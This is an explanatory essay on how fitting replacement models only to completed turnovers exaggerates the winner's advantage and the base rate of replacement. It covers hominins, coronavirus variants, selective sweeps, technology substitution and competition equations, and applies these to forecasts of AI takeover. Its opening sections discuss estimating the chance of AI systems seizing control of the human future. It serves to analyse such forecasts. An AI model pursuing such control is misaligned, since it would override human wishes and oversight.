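# Selection bias in models of population replacement, and what it does to forecasts of AI takeover

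## What does it mean to fit a replacement model only to completed turnovers?

A model of population replacement describes how one population takes the place of another, as when a new strain of a virus displaces the old one, an introduced species crowds out a native one, or settlers push aside the people already living on the land. Researchers usually build such models from completed replacements. Choosing cases by how they ended is called selecting on the outcome, and it makes replacement look more certain, and the winner stronger, than it was. This bias matters for AI forecasts because some people use past replacements to estimate the chance of an AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining control over the human future against human wishes, with or without human extinction.

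The blogger Scott Alexander gave an example in 2023 in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. He wrote that a sapient species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times (*Australopithecus* to *Homo habilis*, *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and so on), and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. He therefore put the base rate for smarter successors killing everyone at "about 100%".

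Alexander used the dozen species to answer an imagined opponent who counts a hundred major inventions since agriculture, notes that none of them killed humanity, and arrives at about 0%. His point was that anyone can argue this way, which readers of the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis", and that preferring one base rate to another takes an argument. His own forecast was a 33% chance of human extinction from AI.

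Still, the 100% is worth taking apart, because the way he got it is so common: list the replacements, then ask how many of them were replacements. (The 0% has a similar fault. Had one of the hundred inventions killed everybody, nobody would be around to count it.)

### What the hominin count leaves out

Researchers dispute whether the first of the two links Alexander names is a step between two kinds of hominin. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line, and an older account traced a single line from *Australopithecus* through *habilis* and *erectus* to us. Davies, Gunz and colleagues (2024), in *Dental morphology in Homo habilis and its implications*, call that account "overly simplistic". They compared the dentine surface beneath the worn enamel of *habilis* teeth with a large sample of other hominin teeth, and found that most of the *habilis*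 specimens had more in common with *Australopithecus* than with later *Homo*. A 2026 commentary, *An identity for the inscrutable Homo habilis*, doubts that the species belongs in *Homo* at all. *Australopithecus* also did not disappear promptly once *Homo* appeared. Villmoare, Delezene and colleagues (2025), in *New discoveries of Australopithecus and Homo from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia*, found *Homo* at that site at 2.78 and 2.59 million years ago and *Australopithecus* in between, at 2.63 million. They put as many as four hominin lineages in eastern Africa in a half-million-year period that includes these dates.

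The link from *habilis* to *erectus* is weaker. *Implications of new early Homo fossils from Ileret, east of Lake Turkana* (Spoor, Leakey and colleagues, 2007) describes a *habilis* jaw recent enough to show that the two species shared a Kenyan lake basin for almost half a million years. That makes it unlikely that *habilis* simply turned into *erectus*. *Erectus* may still have contributed to the eventual extinction of *habilis*, but anyone who had scored the contact at any time in those half a million years would have recorded "coexistence".

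The count leaves out other neighbours. *Footprint evidence for locomotor diversity and shared habitats among early Pleistocene hominins* (Hatala, Roach and colleagues, 2024) describes an excavated lakeshore surface, about 1.5 million years old, where two kinds of walker left tracks in the mud within hours or days of each other. Some prints have the arched shape of a modern human step, while a long trackway beside them is much flatter. Hatala and colleagues attribute the two gaits to *Homo erectus* and *Paranthropus boisei*, a relative outside Alexander's chain. The count also omits *Homo naledi*, which survived into the late Middle Pleistocene. No palaeoanthropologist anticipated that survival, according to *Homo naledi and Pleistocene hominin evolution in subequatorial Africa*.

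*Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) provides the fullest set of dates. It estimates when 17 hominin species arose and died out, correcting for the incomplete fossil record. In three pairs that researchers usually treat as ancestor and descendant, the ancestor would have had to survive alongside its descendant. For instance, *Paranthropus aethiopicus* and *Paranthropus boisei* overlapped for more than half a million years.

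In their table, 16 of the 17 species are extinct, and on the corrected dates the survivor, *Homo sapiens*, is the youngest. So in any pair of species from the list, the earlier one, the "predecessor", is extinct. The result would therefore be 100% whether competition or climate had caused every extinction. Most of the "successors" are extinct too, but the count doesn't include this as a failure.

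Some of the evidence supports Alexander. Across all hominins, van Holstein and Foley found no clear link between extinction and the number of species alive, which fits a large role for climate. Within *Homo*, however, they found a strong and very unusual pattern: extinction rates were lower when more species were alive. One explanation they offer is that a single innovating species repeatedly replaced several others at about the same time, with *Homo sapiens* as the latest case. They cannot rule out climate there either. A fair recount would probably still include some real replacements, but it would no longer consist only of a dozen clean ones.

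### Replacement models and how to fit one

A replacement model is a rule for how the newcomer's share of the whole changes with time. (Throughout, the newcomer is the population, variant or group that arrives, and the resident is the one already in place.) The simplest rule gives the newcomer a constant edge. Suppose there is one newcomer for every 99 residents, and in each generation the newcomers multiply 10% faster. That 10% is the selection coefficient, written *s*: the relative growth advantage of one variant over another per generation. If *p* is the newcomer's share, the ratio of newcomers to residents after *t* generations is

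$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^t$$

The ratio grows by the same factor each time, but the share cannot pass 100%, so it traces an S lying on its side:

```
generation   newcomer's share
    0          1%  #
   10          3%  #
   20          6%  ###
   30         15%  ########
   40         31%  ################
   50         54%  ###########################
   60         75%  ######################################
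   70         89%  ############################################
   80         95%  ################################################
   90         98%  #################################################
  100         99%  ##################################################
```

Replacement follows a logistic curve, in which very little seems to happen for the first 20 generations, most of the change comes in the middle 40, and the last residents take a long time to disappear.

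To fit the model, a researcher takes the shares observed at various dates and finds the value of *s* whose curve passes closest to them. The coronavirus pandemic supplied unusually good data for this. *Evaluating the Effects of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Mutation D614G on Transmissibility and Pathogenicity* estimated *s* for an early mutation that turned a version of the virus labelled 614D into one labelled 614G. It modelled 614D infections as growing at a rate *r* and 614G infections at *r*(1 + *s*), and estimated *s* from the dates of British samples. It counted only clusters of infection first detected in January or February 2020, because a rush of imported cases in March could have distorted the comparison.

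Such fits can be very close. In *Global estimates of the fitness advantage of SARS-CoV-2 variant Omicron*, the modelled share of Omicron differed from the observed weekly share by 2.5 percentage points on average. The speed of the S-curve varies among the variants that take over. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Major Genetic Lineages in Moscow* reports that Omicron took about 38 days to pass half of cases there, while Delta took about 75. The estimate of *s* can also change a lot during a rise. In *Inferring effects of mutations on SARS-CoV-2 transmission from genomic surveillance data*, the estimate for the Alpha variant's new mutations rose from around 15% when British authorities first flagged the variant to around 45% when they upgraded the warning.

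All of these variants replaced older ones, and the pattern extends beyond the examples chosen here. *Predicting the Trajectory of Replacements of SARS-CoV-2 Variants Using Relative Reproduction Numbers* describes the earlier literature as work on "new variants that have replaced old ones". Studying Delta is the right way to learn how much faster it spreads than Alpha. The problem arises when someone applies a curve fitted only to successful variants to a newcomer whose outcome is still open.

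Geneticists call the same process a selective sweep. A favoured genetic variant starts out rare and spreads until it makes up the whole population, a point called fixation. Introductory accounts often describe sweeps as if they always reach fixation. *Scalable linkage-disequilibrium-based selective sweep detection* describes a beneficial variant becoming more frequent until "eventually all individuals of the population will possess it". Cheng and Steinrücken (2024), in *Population Genomic Scans for Natural Selection and Demography*, are more careful and include cases where fixation does not happen. Chance can eliminate a strongly beneficial mutation right after it appears. In an incomplete sweep, the variant loses its advantage and stops short of fixation. Balancing selection keeps both variants in the population.

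### Contact events and their outcomes

Those exceptions have counterparts well outside genetics. A contact event is one occasion on which a newcomer meets a resident and could in principle displace it, whatever happens next. Because the definition doesn't depend on the outcome, an observer can record the event before knowing the result. There are five possible outcomes. The counts in the right-hand column are invented for the sake of calculation.

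| Outcome | What happens | Invented count |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer dies out | It never gains a lasting hold | 45 |
| Stalled invasion | It gains ground, then stops short of replacement | 15 |
| Coexistence | Both populations persist, on equal or unequal terms | 20 |
| Reversal | The resident regains ground the newcomer had taken | 10 |
| Completed turnover | The newcomer ends up in the resident's place | 10 |

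The outcome of contact between two populations can depend on when one looks. The ecological principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species that compete for exactly the same things cannot coexist indefinitely, but exclusion may take a very long time. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* concerns Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* in France and northern Spain. An overlap of that length spans many human generations, and it would have looked like coexistence to anyone living through it. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* also argues against a rapid and straightforward replacement. Anyone counting contact events therefore needs to choose a date at which to score them.

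A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case, and the base rate is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome. Using past cases to predict a new one works well for everyday tasks. *Inside/Outside View*, a LessWrong wiki entry, cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished, on average, one day before it. When asked when they had finished earlier essays, they said one day before the deadline. In the same entry, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this year's essay closely resembles last year's, whereas the invention of the internet does not much resemble the invention of agriculture, and that people who disagree about which reference class to use have no way to settle it.

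That objection concerns which reference class to use. Selecting cases by their outcome is a separate fault, and agreeing on a class doesn't fix it. If Cowen and Alexander agreed on "arrivals of a more capable species" but listed only the arrivals that ended in replacement, they would still get a replacement rate of 100%.

### Three errors

Suppose a researcher studies only the ten completed turnovers in the table. Three things go wrong, and they need separate repairs.

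One result is an inflated estimate of the winner's advantage. Suppose the newcomers in the ten completed cases grew 10% faster than the residents per generation, and those in the other 90 averaged 1% faster. The average over all hundred is 1.9%, so the researcher overstates a typical newcomer's advantage about fivefold. Even for the ten, 10% may be too high, because newcomers that survived the dangerous early period tend to have had good luck as well as a real advantage, and a fitted *s* mixes the two. Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, worked out the parallel effect for groups of species whose underlying chances of splitting and dying out never change. The groups that survive for hundreds of millions of years still appear to start with a burst of diversification, because those without one mostly died out early. Under the rates in their main example, only 2.1% of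 groups last 500 million years. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, a study of antibody-producing immune cells, found the same false early jump in lineages known only from their survivors. Working out how large this effect is for replacements, and when it fades, takes some mathematics about conditioning on success.

Another is a model that can only end in replacement. In the formula above, any positive *s* carries the newcomer to 100%, any negative *s* carries it to zero, and an *s* of exactly zero keeps both populations at their starting shares. No constant *s* describes a newcomer that climbs to 40% and stops, so a curve fitted to the early years of one of the 15 stalled invasions might match the data closely and still forecast a takeover that never came. Adding more failures to the data would not fix this. Modeling a stall requires a different equation,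 such as the ones ecologists use for competing species.

The remaining error is calculating a base rate without counting the failures. If ten out of a hundred contacts ended in completed turnover, the rate is 10%, but a study of only those ten cases would put it at 100%. This error involves no curve fitting, so it can appear in an argument that contains no model, as it does with the dozen hominins. Counting only some of the failures still inflates the rate. If the historical record preserved all ten completed turnovers but only 30 of the 90 failures, a researcher who counted every recorded case would report ten in 40, or 25%.

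The 10% figure may not be the right estimate for the next newcomer, because it counts all hundred contacts, including 45 in which the newcomer never got a lasting hold. Of the 55 in which it did, ten ended in completed turnover, so 18% is a better starting estimate for a newcomer that already has a lasting hold. Anyone making a numerical forecast of AI takeover has to make the same choice of denominator.

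## How does selecting completed replacements exaggerate the winner's advantage?

A fitted *s* reflects both a winner's real advantage and its good luck while it was still rare. In simple models, population geneticists can calculate how much this luck speeds up the rise, and the amount depends heavily on which stage of the rise they look at.

The simplest model has a constant population of *N* haploid individuals, each carrying one copy of each gene. A newcomer variant makes up a share *x* of the population and has a selection coefficient *s*. Selection raises the share by *s x*(1 − *x*) per generation on average, which gives the logistic curve again. The share also changes by chance, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. This random change, called genetic drift, has a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/*N* per generation, so it is weaker in large populations. If no further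 mutations arrive, the newcomer eventually dies out or reaches fixation.

### The chance of reaching fixation

Let *u*(*x*) be the probability that a newcomer now at share *x* eventually fixes. Letting one generation pass cannot change that probability on average. (If it could, the original figure would have been wrong.) For small changes in *x*, this condition becomes

$$s\,x(1-x)\,u'(x)+\frac{x(1-x)}{2N}\,u''(x)=0$$

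The factor *x*(1 − *x*) cancels, which leaves *u*″ = −2*Ns u*′. The solution that equals 0 when the newcomer is extinct and 1 when it has fixed is

$$u(x)=\frac{1-e^{-2Nsx}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

*Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* gives the probability that a single copy of a variant fixes, which is 1/*N* when neither variant has an advantage. If the population is large and the advantage *s* is small, the probability is roughly 2*s*. So a single copy of a variant that grows 1% faster than the rest of the population still dies out about 98 times in 100.

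Newcomers with a larger advantage are more likely to take over, so the winners are unrepresentative of newcomers as a whole. Suppose half of all newcomers have a 1% advantage and half have 5%, and each starts as a single copy in a large population. The average newcomer has a 3% advantage, but the 5% newcomers take over almost five times as often, so the average among completed turnovers is about 4.3%. Luck also makes the winners' advantage look larger than it really was.

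### Keeping only the paths that fix

If we run the same contact many times and discard every run in which the newcomer dies out, we can describe the remaining runs with a Doob transform, which *Analysis and rejection sampling of Wright-Fisher diffusion bridges* (2013) applies to this kind of population model. As Mafessoni and Lachmann (2015) explain in *Selective Strolls*, the transform multiplies the probability of each possible next step by the chance of fixing from where that step leads, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

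Suppose a variant has no advantage in a population of 1,000, where each step adds or removes one copy with equal probability. Its chance of fixing equals its share of the population. From ten copies, a step up leads to a chance of 11 in 1,000 and a step down to a chance of 9 in 1,000. Among the runs that fix, steps up from ten copies therefore outnumber steps down by 11 to 9, even though the variant has no advantage. From 500 copies the ratio is 501 to 499, too small a difference to notice. From one copy, every step in these runs goes up, because a step down would have eliminated the variant.

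With selection included, the reweighting adds a term to the average change per generation: the variance of drift times the relative slope of *u*. Putting in the formula for *u* gives

$$s\,x(1-x)+\frac{x(1-x)}{N}\cdot\frac{u'(x)}{u(x)}=s\,x(1-x)\coth(Nsx)$$

Here coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, coth(*z*) = (*e*^(2*z*) + 1)/(*e*^(2*z*) − 1). It is close to 1/*z* when *z* is small and within 4% of 1 when *z* is above 2. Waxman (2026), in *How deterministic trajectories and their fluctuations underlie allele-frequency statistics*, derives the same result for organisms with two copies of each gene, with *N* replaced by twice the population size.

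If we estimate *s* from how fast the variant rises, using only the runs in which it fixed, we therefore get *s* coth(*Nsx*) instead of *s*. For a neutral variant (*s* = 0), the estimate is 1/(*Nx*), where *Nx* is the number of copies. So a neutral variant that eventually fixes appears to have a 10% advantage when it has ten copies, whatever the population size.

### A population of one thousand

Set *N* = 1,000 and *s* = 0.01. The formulas give these values:

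| Copies | Share | Chance of fixing | Apparent *s* in runs that fix | Apparent *s* if the true *s* were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 18% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 5% | 63% | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 10% | 86% | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 20% | 98% | 0.0104 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 50% | over 99.99% | 0.0100 | 0.002 |

At 1% frequency the apparent advantage is ten times the true one. At 50% it is almost exactly right. (The value of 1.00 in the top row means that a single copy whose line goes on to fix leaves about two copies in the next generation, on average, instead of about one.)

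The right-hand column is more worrying because it shows that, up to about 50 copies, a winner with a real 1% advantage rises at nearly the same apparent speed as a winner with none. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the early part of a completed sweep about whether selection was acting. The difference shows only from about 100 copies on.

A researcher would normally fit a stretch of the curve instead of a single point. Without random fluctuations, the newcomer would need 240 generations to climb from 1% to 10%. In the runs where it eventually takes over the whole population, it first reaches 10% after about 90 generations on average. Fitting the logistic formula to that climb gives an *s* of about 0.027, nearly three times the true value. A fit to the climb from 20% to 80% would be almost unaffected.

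Since coth(*Nsx*) depends only on the number of copies times *s*, the inflation has mostly gone once that product reaches 2. This takes 200 copies with a 1% advantage, but only 20 with a 10% advantage. A strongly favoured newcomer therefore outgrows the effect while it is still too rare for most surveys to find. In real populations, however, *N* is the effective size, meaning the size of an idealised population that drifts as much as the real one. If a few individuals produce most of the offspring, the effective size can be far below the headcount, and the newcomer must be correspondingly more numerous before its growth rate is reliable.

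The exaggeration also depends on where the record begins. Yu, Etheridge and Cuthbertson (2008), in *Fixation Probability for Competing Selective Sweeps*, point out that in a large population the variant is either very rare or very common for almost all of a sweep. A record that starts from the first appearance will therefore contain a long early phase, when luck has the most effect on the variant's growth.

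### Selection that never happened

Zhao, Lascoux and colleagues called the extra push "fictitious selection" in *The characteristic trajectory of a fixing allele* (2013). They studied the average path of variants that fix by a given date. They showed that this path matches the average path in a population that isn't filtered by outcome, if a fictitious force is added to the real selection. This force arises only from excluding the variants that failed to fix by that date. It varies with the variant's frequency and can be much larger than any real selection. When they tried to reproduce the average path with plain selection in an infinite population, their estimates of selection could be off by more than 1000% or have the wrong sign.

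The wrong sign follows from the formula, because *s* coth(*Nsx*) stays the same when *s* is replaced by −*s*. Among runs that fix, a variant with a 1% disadvantage rises in the same way as a variant with a 1% advantage. Waxman notes this symmetry, and Mafessoni and Lachmann report that in a simple haploid model, the average time to fixation is also equal for an advantage and a disadvantage of the same size. Speed is an even poorer guide to advantage in organisms with two copies of each gene, where Mafessoni and Lachmann found that some weakly favoured variants take up to 5% longer to fix than variants with no advantage.

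The sign does change how often the newcomer fixes. In the population of 1,000, a single copy with a 1% advantage succeeds about 2 times in 100, and a single copy with a 1% disadvantage about 4 times in 100 billion. So when the advantage is small enough for these formulas to hold, the evidence that the winner was better lies in the failed attempts, which a collection of completed turnovers leaves out.

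In practice, this ambiguity matters only when selection is weak. When the winner's growth rate differed from the resident's by 1%, the odds just given are enough to conclude that the winner grew faster, even without a careful count of failures. But in the same population, a variant with a 0.1% advantage fixes only about seven times as often as one with a 0.1% disadvantage. If the two kinds arose equally often, variants less fit than the resident would account for about one in eight completed replacements. The real proportion could be higher, since harmful mutations generally arise more often than helpful ones.

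Fictitious selection also distorts forecasts. Waxman considers a population of 3,000 organisms with 6,000 gene copies and a variant with an advantage of about 1.7%. The variant is almost certain to fix (reach 100%) if it starts with 300 copies, but it fixes about 63% of the time if it starts with 30 and about 10% if it starts with 3. The ordinary logistic curve rises to 100% from all three starting points. Averaged over many populations, the share of a variant that began with 30 copies levels off at 63%, because over a third of the populations have lost it. Waxman adds that an intermediate frequency is "not itself evidence that the allele will ultimately fix".

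### When the less fit type wins

Valleriani (2016), in *A conditional likelihood is required to estimate the selection coefficient*, tested a standard method for estimating *s* on records with a known ending. For each possible *s*, the method calculates a likelihood, which is the probability that a population with that *s* would have produced the observed record. The researcher then picks the *s* with the highest likelihood.

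Valleriani simulated populations that started with 27 copies each of two types, A and B, and made A twice as fit. He used two models. In the Moran model, one individual at a time reproduces and its offspring replaces another individual. In the Wright-Fisher model, a whole new generation replaces the old one at once, and in his version each individual had two gene copies. The records covered 500 steps of the Moran model or 100 generations of the Wright-Fisher model. He fixed the ending in advance, so that B finished with either 40 or all 54 of the copies. The records either ran up to the ending or stopped long before it, as when data come from old bones and living people but nothing survives from the time between. The two endings and two kinds of record made four cases, and he ran each case 100 times in each model.

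| Record | How B ends | Ordinary estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs up to the ending | 40 of 54 copies | Almost no advantage to either type |
| Runs up to the ending | Fixed | B fitter |
| Stops long before the ending | 40 of 54 copies | Close to the truth in the Moran model; almost no advantage in the Wright-Fisher model |
| Stops long before the ending | Fixed | B fitter |

(In the Wright-Fisher runs, "fixed" means one copy short of fixation, because runs that actually fixed were too short to analyse.)

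So whenever B won, the ordinary method estimated that B was fitter, although the data had been generated with A twice as fit. The wrong value of *s* fitted the record well, so a researcher would have had no warning of the error. Valleriani stresses that nobody could have confirmed or rejected the result without knowing how he had generated the data.

The simulations are extreme, however. In the Moran model, a type half as fit as its rival wins from equal starting numbers about once in 134 million attempts. Valleriani got his runs by simulating only paths with the required ending, and a record of real completed turnovers would almost never contain such a case. The simulations show how wrong an estimate can be when the ending is given, but not how often real estimates are that wrong. Judging by the formulas above, large errors should be common only for newcomers that were rare or weakly favoured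 during the period studied.

### The conditional likelihood

Valleriani's remedy is to divide out the ending:

$$L_c(s)=\frac{\text{probability of the whole record, ending included, given } s}{\text{probability of that ending, given } s}$$

A large advantage for B raises the probability of a record in which B wins, but it also raises the probability that B wins at all. Dividing the first probability by the second stops B's victory from counting as evidence of its advantage, and leaves only the evidence from the ups and downs along the way. In Valleriani's tests, this conditional likelihood recovered A's advantage in all four cases and both models. The estimates were least certain when the record ran up to B's fixation, where the curve of *L*<sub>c</sub> had two peaks, one of them close to the wrong estimate given by the ordinary likelihood.

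Those two peaks probably reflect the symmetry between advantage and disadvantage. The symmetry is exact only for small *s*, and a twofold difference in fitness is far outside that range, which would explain why Valleriani could still tell which type was fitter. With an advantage of 1%, the conditional likelihood of a completed sweep would have two nearly equal peaks, at +1% and −1%. The method can remove fictitious selection from the size of an estimate, but a researcher would still need to know something about how often such newcomers fail to determine the sign.

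To use the method, the researcher must also know the population size, the final state and when it occurred. Above all, Valleriani says, they must know the correct model of how the population changes, because both the numerator and the denominator are calculated from it. These requirements are reasonable for genes in a laboratory culture, but no one has a model of one hominin replacing another that is good enough to calculate how probable the final state was under each value of *s*.

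Valleriani goes further and argues that any single historical record needs the conditional likelihood, because a single path represents only those paths that share its beginning and end. That seems too strong. If a researcher chooses a variant before knowing its fate, that fate is evidence about *s*, and dividing it out wastes information. Valleriani's simulations can't settle this, because he imposed the ending on every run. The conditional likelihood is right for cases that entered the study because of how they ended. Valleriani recommends the ordinary method when many parallel populations are free to end in any way, as in evolution experiments.

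A cruder failure, an infinite estimate of *s*, can be seen without conditioning. It occurs when a variant is at partial frequency in the first sample and fixed in every later one, because the ordinary likelihood then keeps rising as *s* increases. The simulations in *Inference of Selection from Genetic Time Series Using Various Parametric Approximations* produced a family of such cases, even though the data were fitted with the same model that had generated them.

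### Ancient DNA in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who study ancient DNA can now follow millions of variants over thousands of years, and some recent methods still use the ordinary likelihood. *Selection Estimation from Genetic Time-Series Data* (November 2025) starts from the variant's initial frequency and doesn't condition on its fate. *A novel expectation-maximization approach to infer general diploid selection* (Fine and Steinrücken, 2025) does the same. Waxman mentions ancient DNA as a possible future use for the conditional formulas.

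This mostly does no harm, because these studies scan variants regardless of what happened to them, and most of the variants were already common. In their main simulations, Fine and Steinrücken started the variant at 25% in a population of 10,000 people, or 5,000 copies. With that many copies, fictitious selection is at most about 0.0002 for a neutral variant, much smaller than the advantages of 0.005 to 0.05 they were trying to detect. Their estimates were accurate and generally unbiased, as the formula predicts.

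The bias returned when Fine and Steinrücken kept only the statistically significant results. For variants with a true *s* of zero or 0.005, the estimates that passed the test were strongly biased, since only extreme ones could pass. They call this a "winner's curse". Selecting for significance is different from selecting for fixation, but both keep lucky runs and drop equally good but unlucky ones. *Genomics of Experimental Adaptive Radiation in the Cryptic Coloration of Feather Lice* shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It traces variants picked because they differed most between experimental and control populations at 36 months, so their frequencies at 36 months run too high, while those at other dates should be unbiased.

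The largest ancient-DNA scan so far also filters its results by statistical significance. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people and found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection. The median estimated strength of selection at these places is 0.86%, with a typical standard error of 0.17% for common variants. If chance raised an estimate by one standard error, the increase would be about a fifth of the median estimate, which is modest compared with the tenfold inflation in the early phase of a completed sweep.

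Studies limited to completed sweeps would also have very few cases to examine. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) analyzed 7,244 ancient and present-day people from five world regions and confirmed that strong sweeps that reach fixation are rare in recent human evolution. Many variants rose only part of the way, and the strength of selection on them changed over time. In Europe, selection for the variant that lets adults digest milk was strong until about 100 generations ago and then weakened. In East Asia, selection on a variant that affects how the body handles alcohol grew stronger between 150 and 100 generations ago.

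Changes like these are a problem for both the ordinary and the conditional likelihood, because the versions described here assume a constant *s*. Akbari and colleagues make the same assumption to detect selection, then show that it often fails. About a third of the favoured variants they found are new mutations roughly ten times older than they would be if they had always spread at the estimated rate. Another third are the original form of the gene. One variant, which greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies, rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, with an *s* of 2.3%. It has since fallen to about 3%, with an *s* of −1.9%. A curve fitted to the first 6,000 years would have matched the data and predicted eventual fixation.

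## Which replacement models leave no room for a stall or a reversal?

A logistic curve assumes a constant advantage, which always carries the newcomer to 100%, so no logistic curve fitted to the early rise of the tuberculosis variant could have forecast its later fall. The same limit applies outside genetics. *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012) derives the logistic curve for two competing technologies, and the sign of one constant determines which of them dominates in the long run.

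Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996), in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*, list the assumptions behind one common derivation of the S-curve, which treats an innovation as passing from user to user like an infection. One assumption is that nobody who has acquired the innovation ever loses it, which rules out a reversal. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of such models, compares the logistic curve with the Gompertz curve, whose growth starts to slow earlier. The Gompertz curve also only rises, so it doesn't allow a reversal either.

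### Fisher and Pry's seventeen substitutions

The best-known use of the logistic curve outside biology is a model of how new products replace old ones. *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) reported that the model fitted a wide variety of cases "remarkably well". *The dynamics of technological substitutions* (Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil) lists its three assumptions: many technical advances are competing ways of meeting the same need, new technologies often replace old ones completely, and the rate of substitution is proportional to the amount of the old technology left. Once a substitution has begun, its rate constant doesn't change. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 1978) states the central assumption that a substitution that has reached a few percent "will proceed to completion".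 The model therefore allows a new technology to fail while it is very rare, but not to stall at a 40% share.

Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reprints the list of 17 substitutions, which includes detergent for soap, water-based for oil-based house paint, and plastic for hardwood floors. Peterka describes them as a wide variety but gives no rule for how Fisher and Pry chose them. In every entry, the newer product was gaining on the older one, and the list includes no newcomers that failed.

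Some of the substitutions on the list were still under way, though, so it isn't strictly a sample of completed turnovers. For each one, Peterka gives the year in which the newcomer reaches half the market and the "takeover time", the number of years it takes to go from 10% to 90%. For plastic replacing metal in cars, the halfway year is 1981, a decade after the paper appeared, and the takeover time is 16 years. A logistic curve with those values puts plastic at about 6% in 1971, so nearly all of that replacement was a forecast, and cars are still mostly metal.

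Two of the older cases also turned out differently from the model. Synthetic rubber has a halfway year of 1956 and a takeover time of 58 years, which implies a share of about 71% in 1968, 97% in 2000 and over 99% in 2025. At first the curve did well. According to the United Nations industrial agency UNIDO, natural rubber had fallen to about a third of consumption by the late 1960s, which left synthetic rubber with about two thirds. But the UN's food and agriculture agency, FAO, put natural rubber at 40% in 2000, and industry estimates in European Rubber Journal's *IRSG expects significant growth in rubber demand to 2032* put it at 48% of world demand in 2025. (Fisher and Pry may have used figures for a different market, so the comparison is rough.)

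FAO's explanation is that natural rubber has properties that tyre makers need. In 2000 it still made up about half of the rubber in tyres but only 29% of the rubber in other goods, where substitutes work better. Natural rubber's share also recovered partly because the Soviet Union collapsed. The country had used enormous amounts of rubber, over 90% of it synthetic, and much of that demand disappeared from the world total.

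Margarine's replacement of butter, also on the list, fully reversed in the United States. *Butter and Margarine Availability Over the Last Century* (Bentley and Ash, 2016) reports that margarine overtook butter in 1958 and peaked in 1976 at 12 pounds per person a year. By 2005 it had fallen below butter again, although butter cost nearly four times as much. The paper suggests that worries about trans fats in margarine helped butter recover. By 2024 butter consumption had reached 6.8 pounds per person, according to Dairy Foods (2025).

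One way to allow a stall is to let the newcomer's share level off at a ceiling *F* below 100%, a version that Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka attribute to Blackman. But *F* is hard to estimate early enough to be useful. A newcomer with a 5% share grows at 95% of its starting rate if the ceiling is 100%, and at 90% if the ceiling is 50%. Few data sets are clean enough to tell those apart. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) points out that even for the ordinary logistic curve, a researcher needs data from beyond the inflexion point, where growth begins to slow, to determine how long the transition takes.

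A completed replacement is also less final than the two-product equation implies. In the list of 17, the open-hearth furnace replaces the Bessemer process in steelmaking, reaching the halfway point in 1907, and the basic oxygen furnace then replaces the open-hearth furnace, reaching it in 1968. Marchetti and colleagues examined about 300 cases of competing energy sources and found that no source ever took the whole world market. Each peaked at 60% to 70% before a newer one reduced its share. To describe this, they had to change the equations, calculating the share of the oldest source still growing by subtracting all the other shares from the total.

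### Competition with four possible endings

Ecologists have a standard model in which replacement is only one possible result. The Lotka-Volterra competition equations follow the numbers of newcomers, *n*, and residents, *m*:

$$\frac{dn}{dt}=r_n\,n\left(1-\frac{n+\alpha m}{K_n}\right)\qquad\frac{dm}{dt}=r_m\,m\left(1-\frac{m+\beta n}{K_m}\right)$$

Each *r* is a population's growth rate when it has plenty of room. Each *K* is a carrying capacity, the number of that population the place can support when the other is absent. The resident's effect on the newcomer is α. If α is 0.9, one extra resident slows the newcomers' growth 0.9 times as much as one extra newcomer would. The newcomer's effect on the resident, measured the same way, is β.

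The ending depends on how each population fares when it is rare. A few newcomers arriving among *K<sub>m</sub>* residents will multiply if α*K<sub>m</sub>* is less than *K<sub>n</sub>*. If the newcomers later fill the place, a few surviving residents will recover if β*K<sub>n</sub>* is less than *K<sub>m</sub>*. The two conditions are independent, which gives four endings:

| | Rare residents recover (β*K<sub>n</sub>* < *K<sub>m</sub>*) | Rare residents dwindle (β*K<sub>n</sub>* > *K<sub>m</sub>*) |
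|---|---|---|
| Rare newcomers multiply (α*K<sub>m</sub>* < *K<sub>n</sub>*) | Coexistence | Newcomer wins |
| Rare newcomers dwindle (α*K<sub>m</sub>* > *K<sub>n</sub>*) | Resident wins | Whoever is established first wins |

If both carrying capacities are 1 and α is 0.9, rare newcomers grow at a tenth of their full growth rate (1 − 0.9). If β is 1.1, rare residents shrink at a tenth of their full growth rate and die out. If β is 0.9, rare residents recover, and the two populations settle at about 0.53 each (1/1.9).

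The newcomer's growth when rare is identical in the two cases, because β has no bearing on it. The shares stay close for a surprisingly long time. Suppose both populations have an *r* of 1 per generation and the newcomer starts at 1% of a total of 1:

| Generation | Newcomer's share if β = 1.1 | Newcomer's share if β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 7% | 6% |
| 30 | 17% | 13% |
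| 40 | 36% | 23% |
| 60 | 80% | 39% |
| 80 | 97% | 46% |
| 100 | over 99% | 49% |

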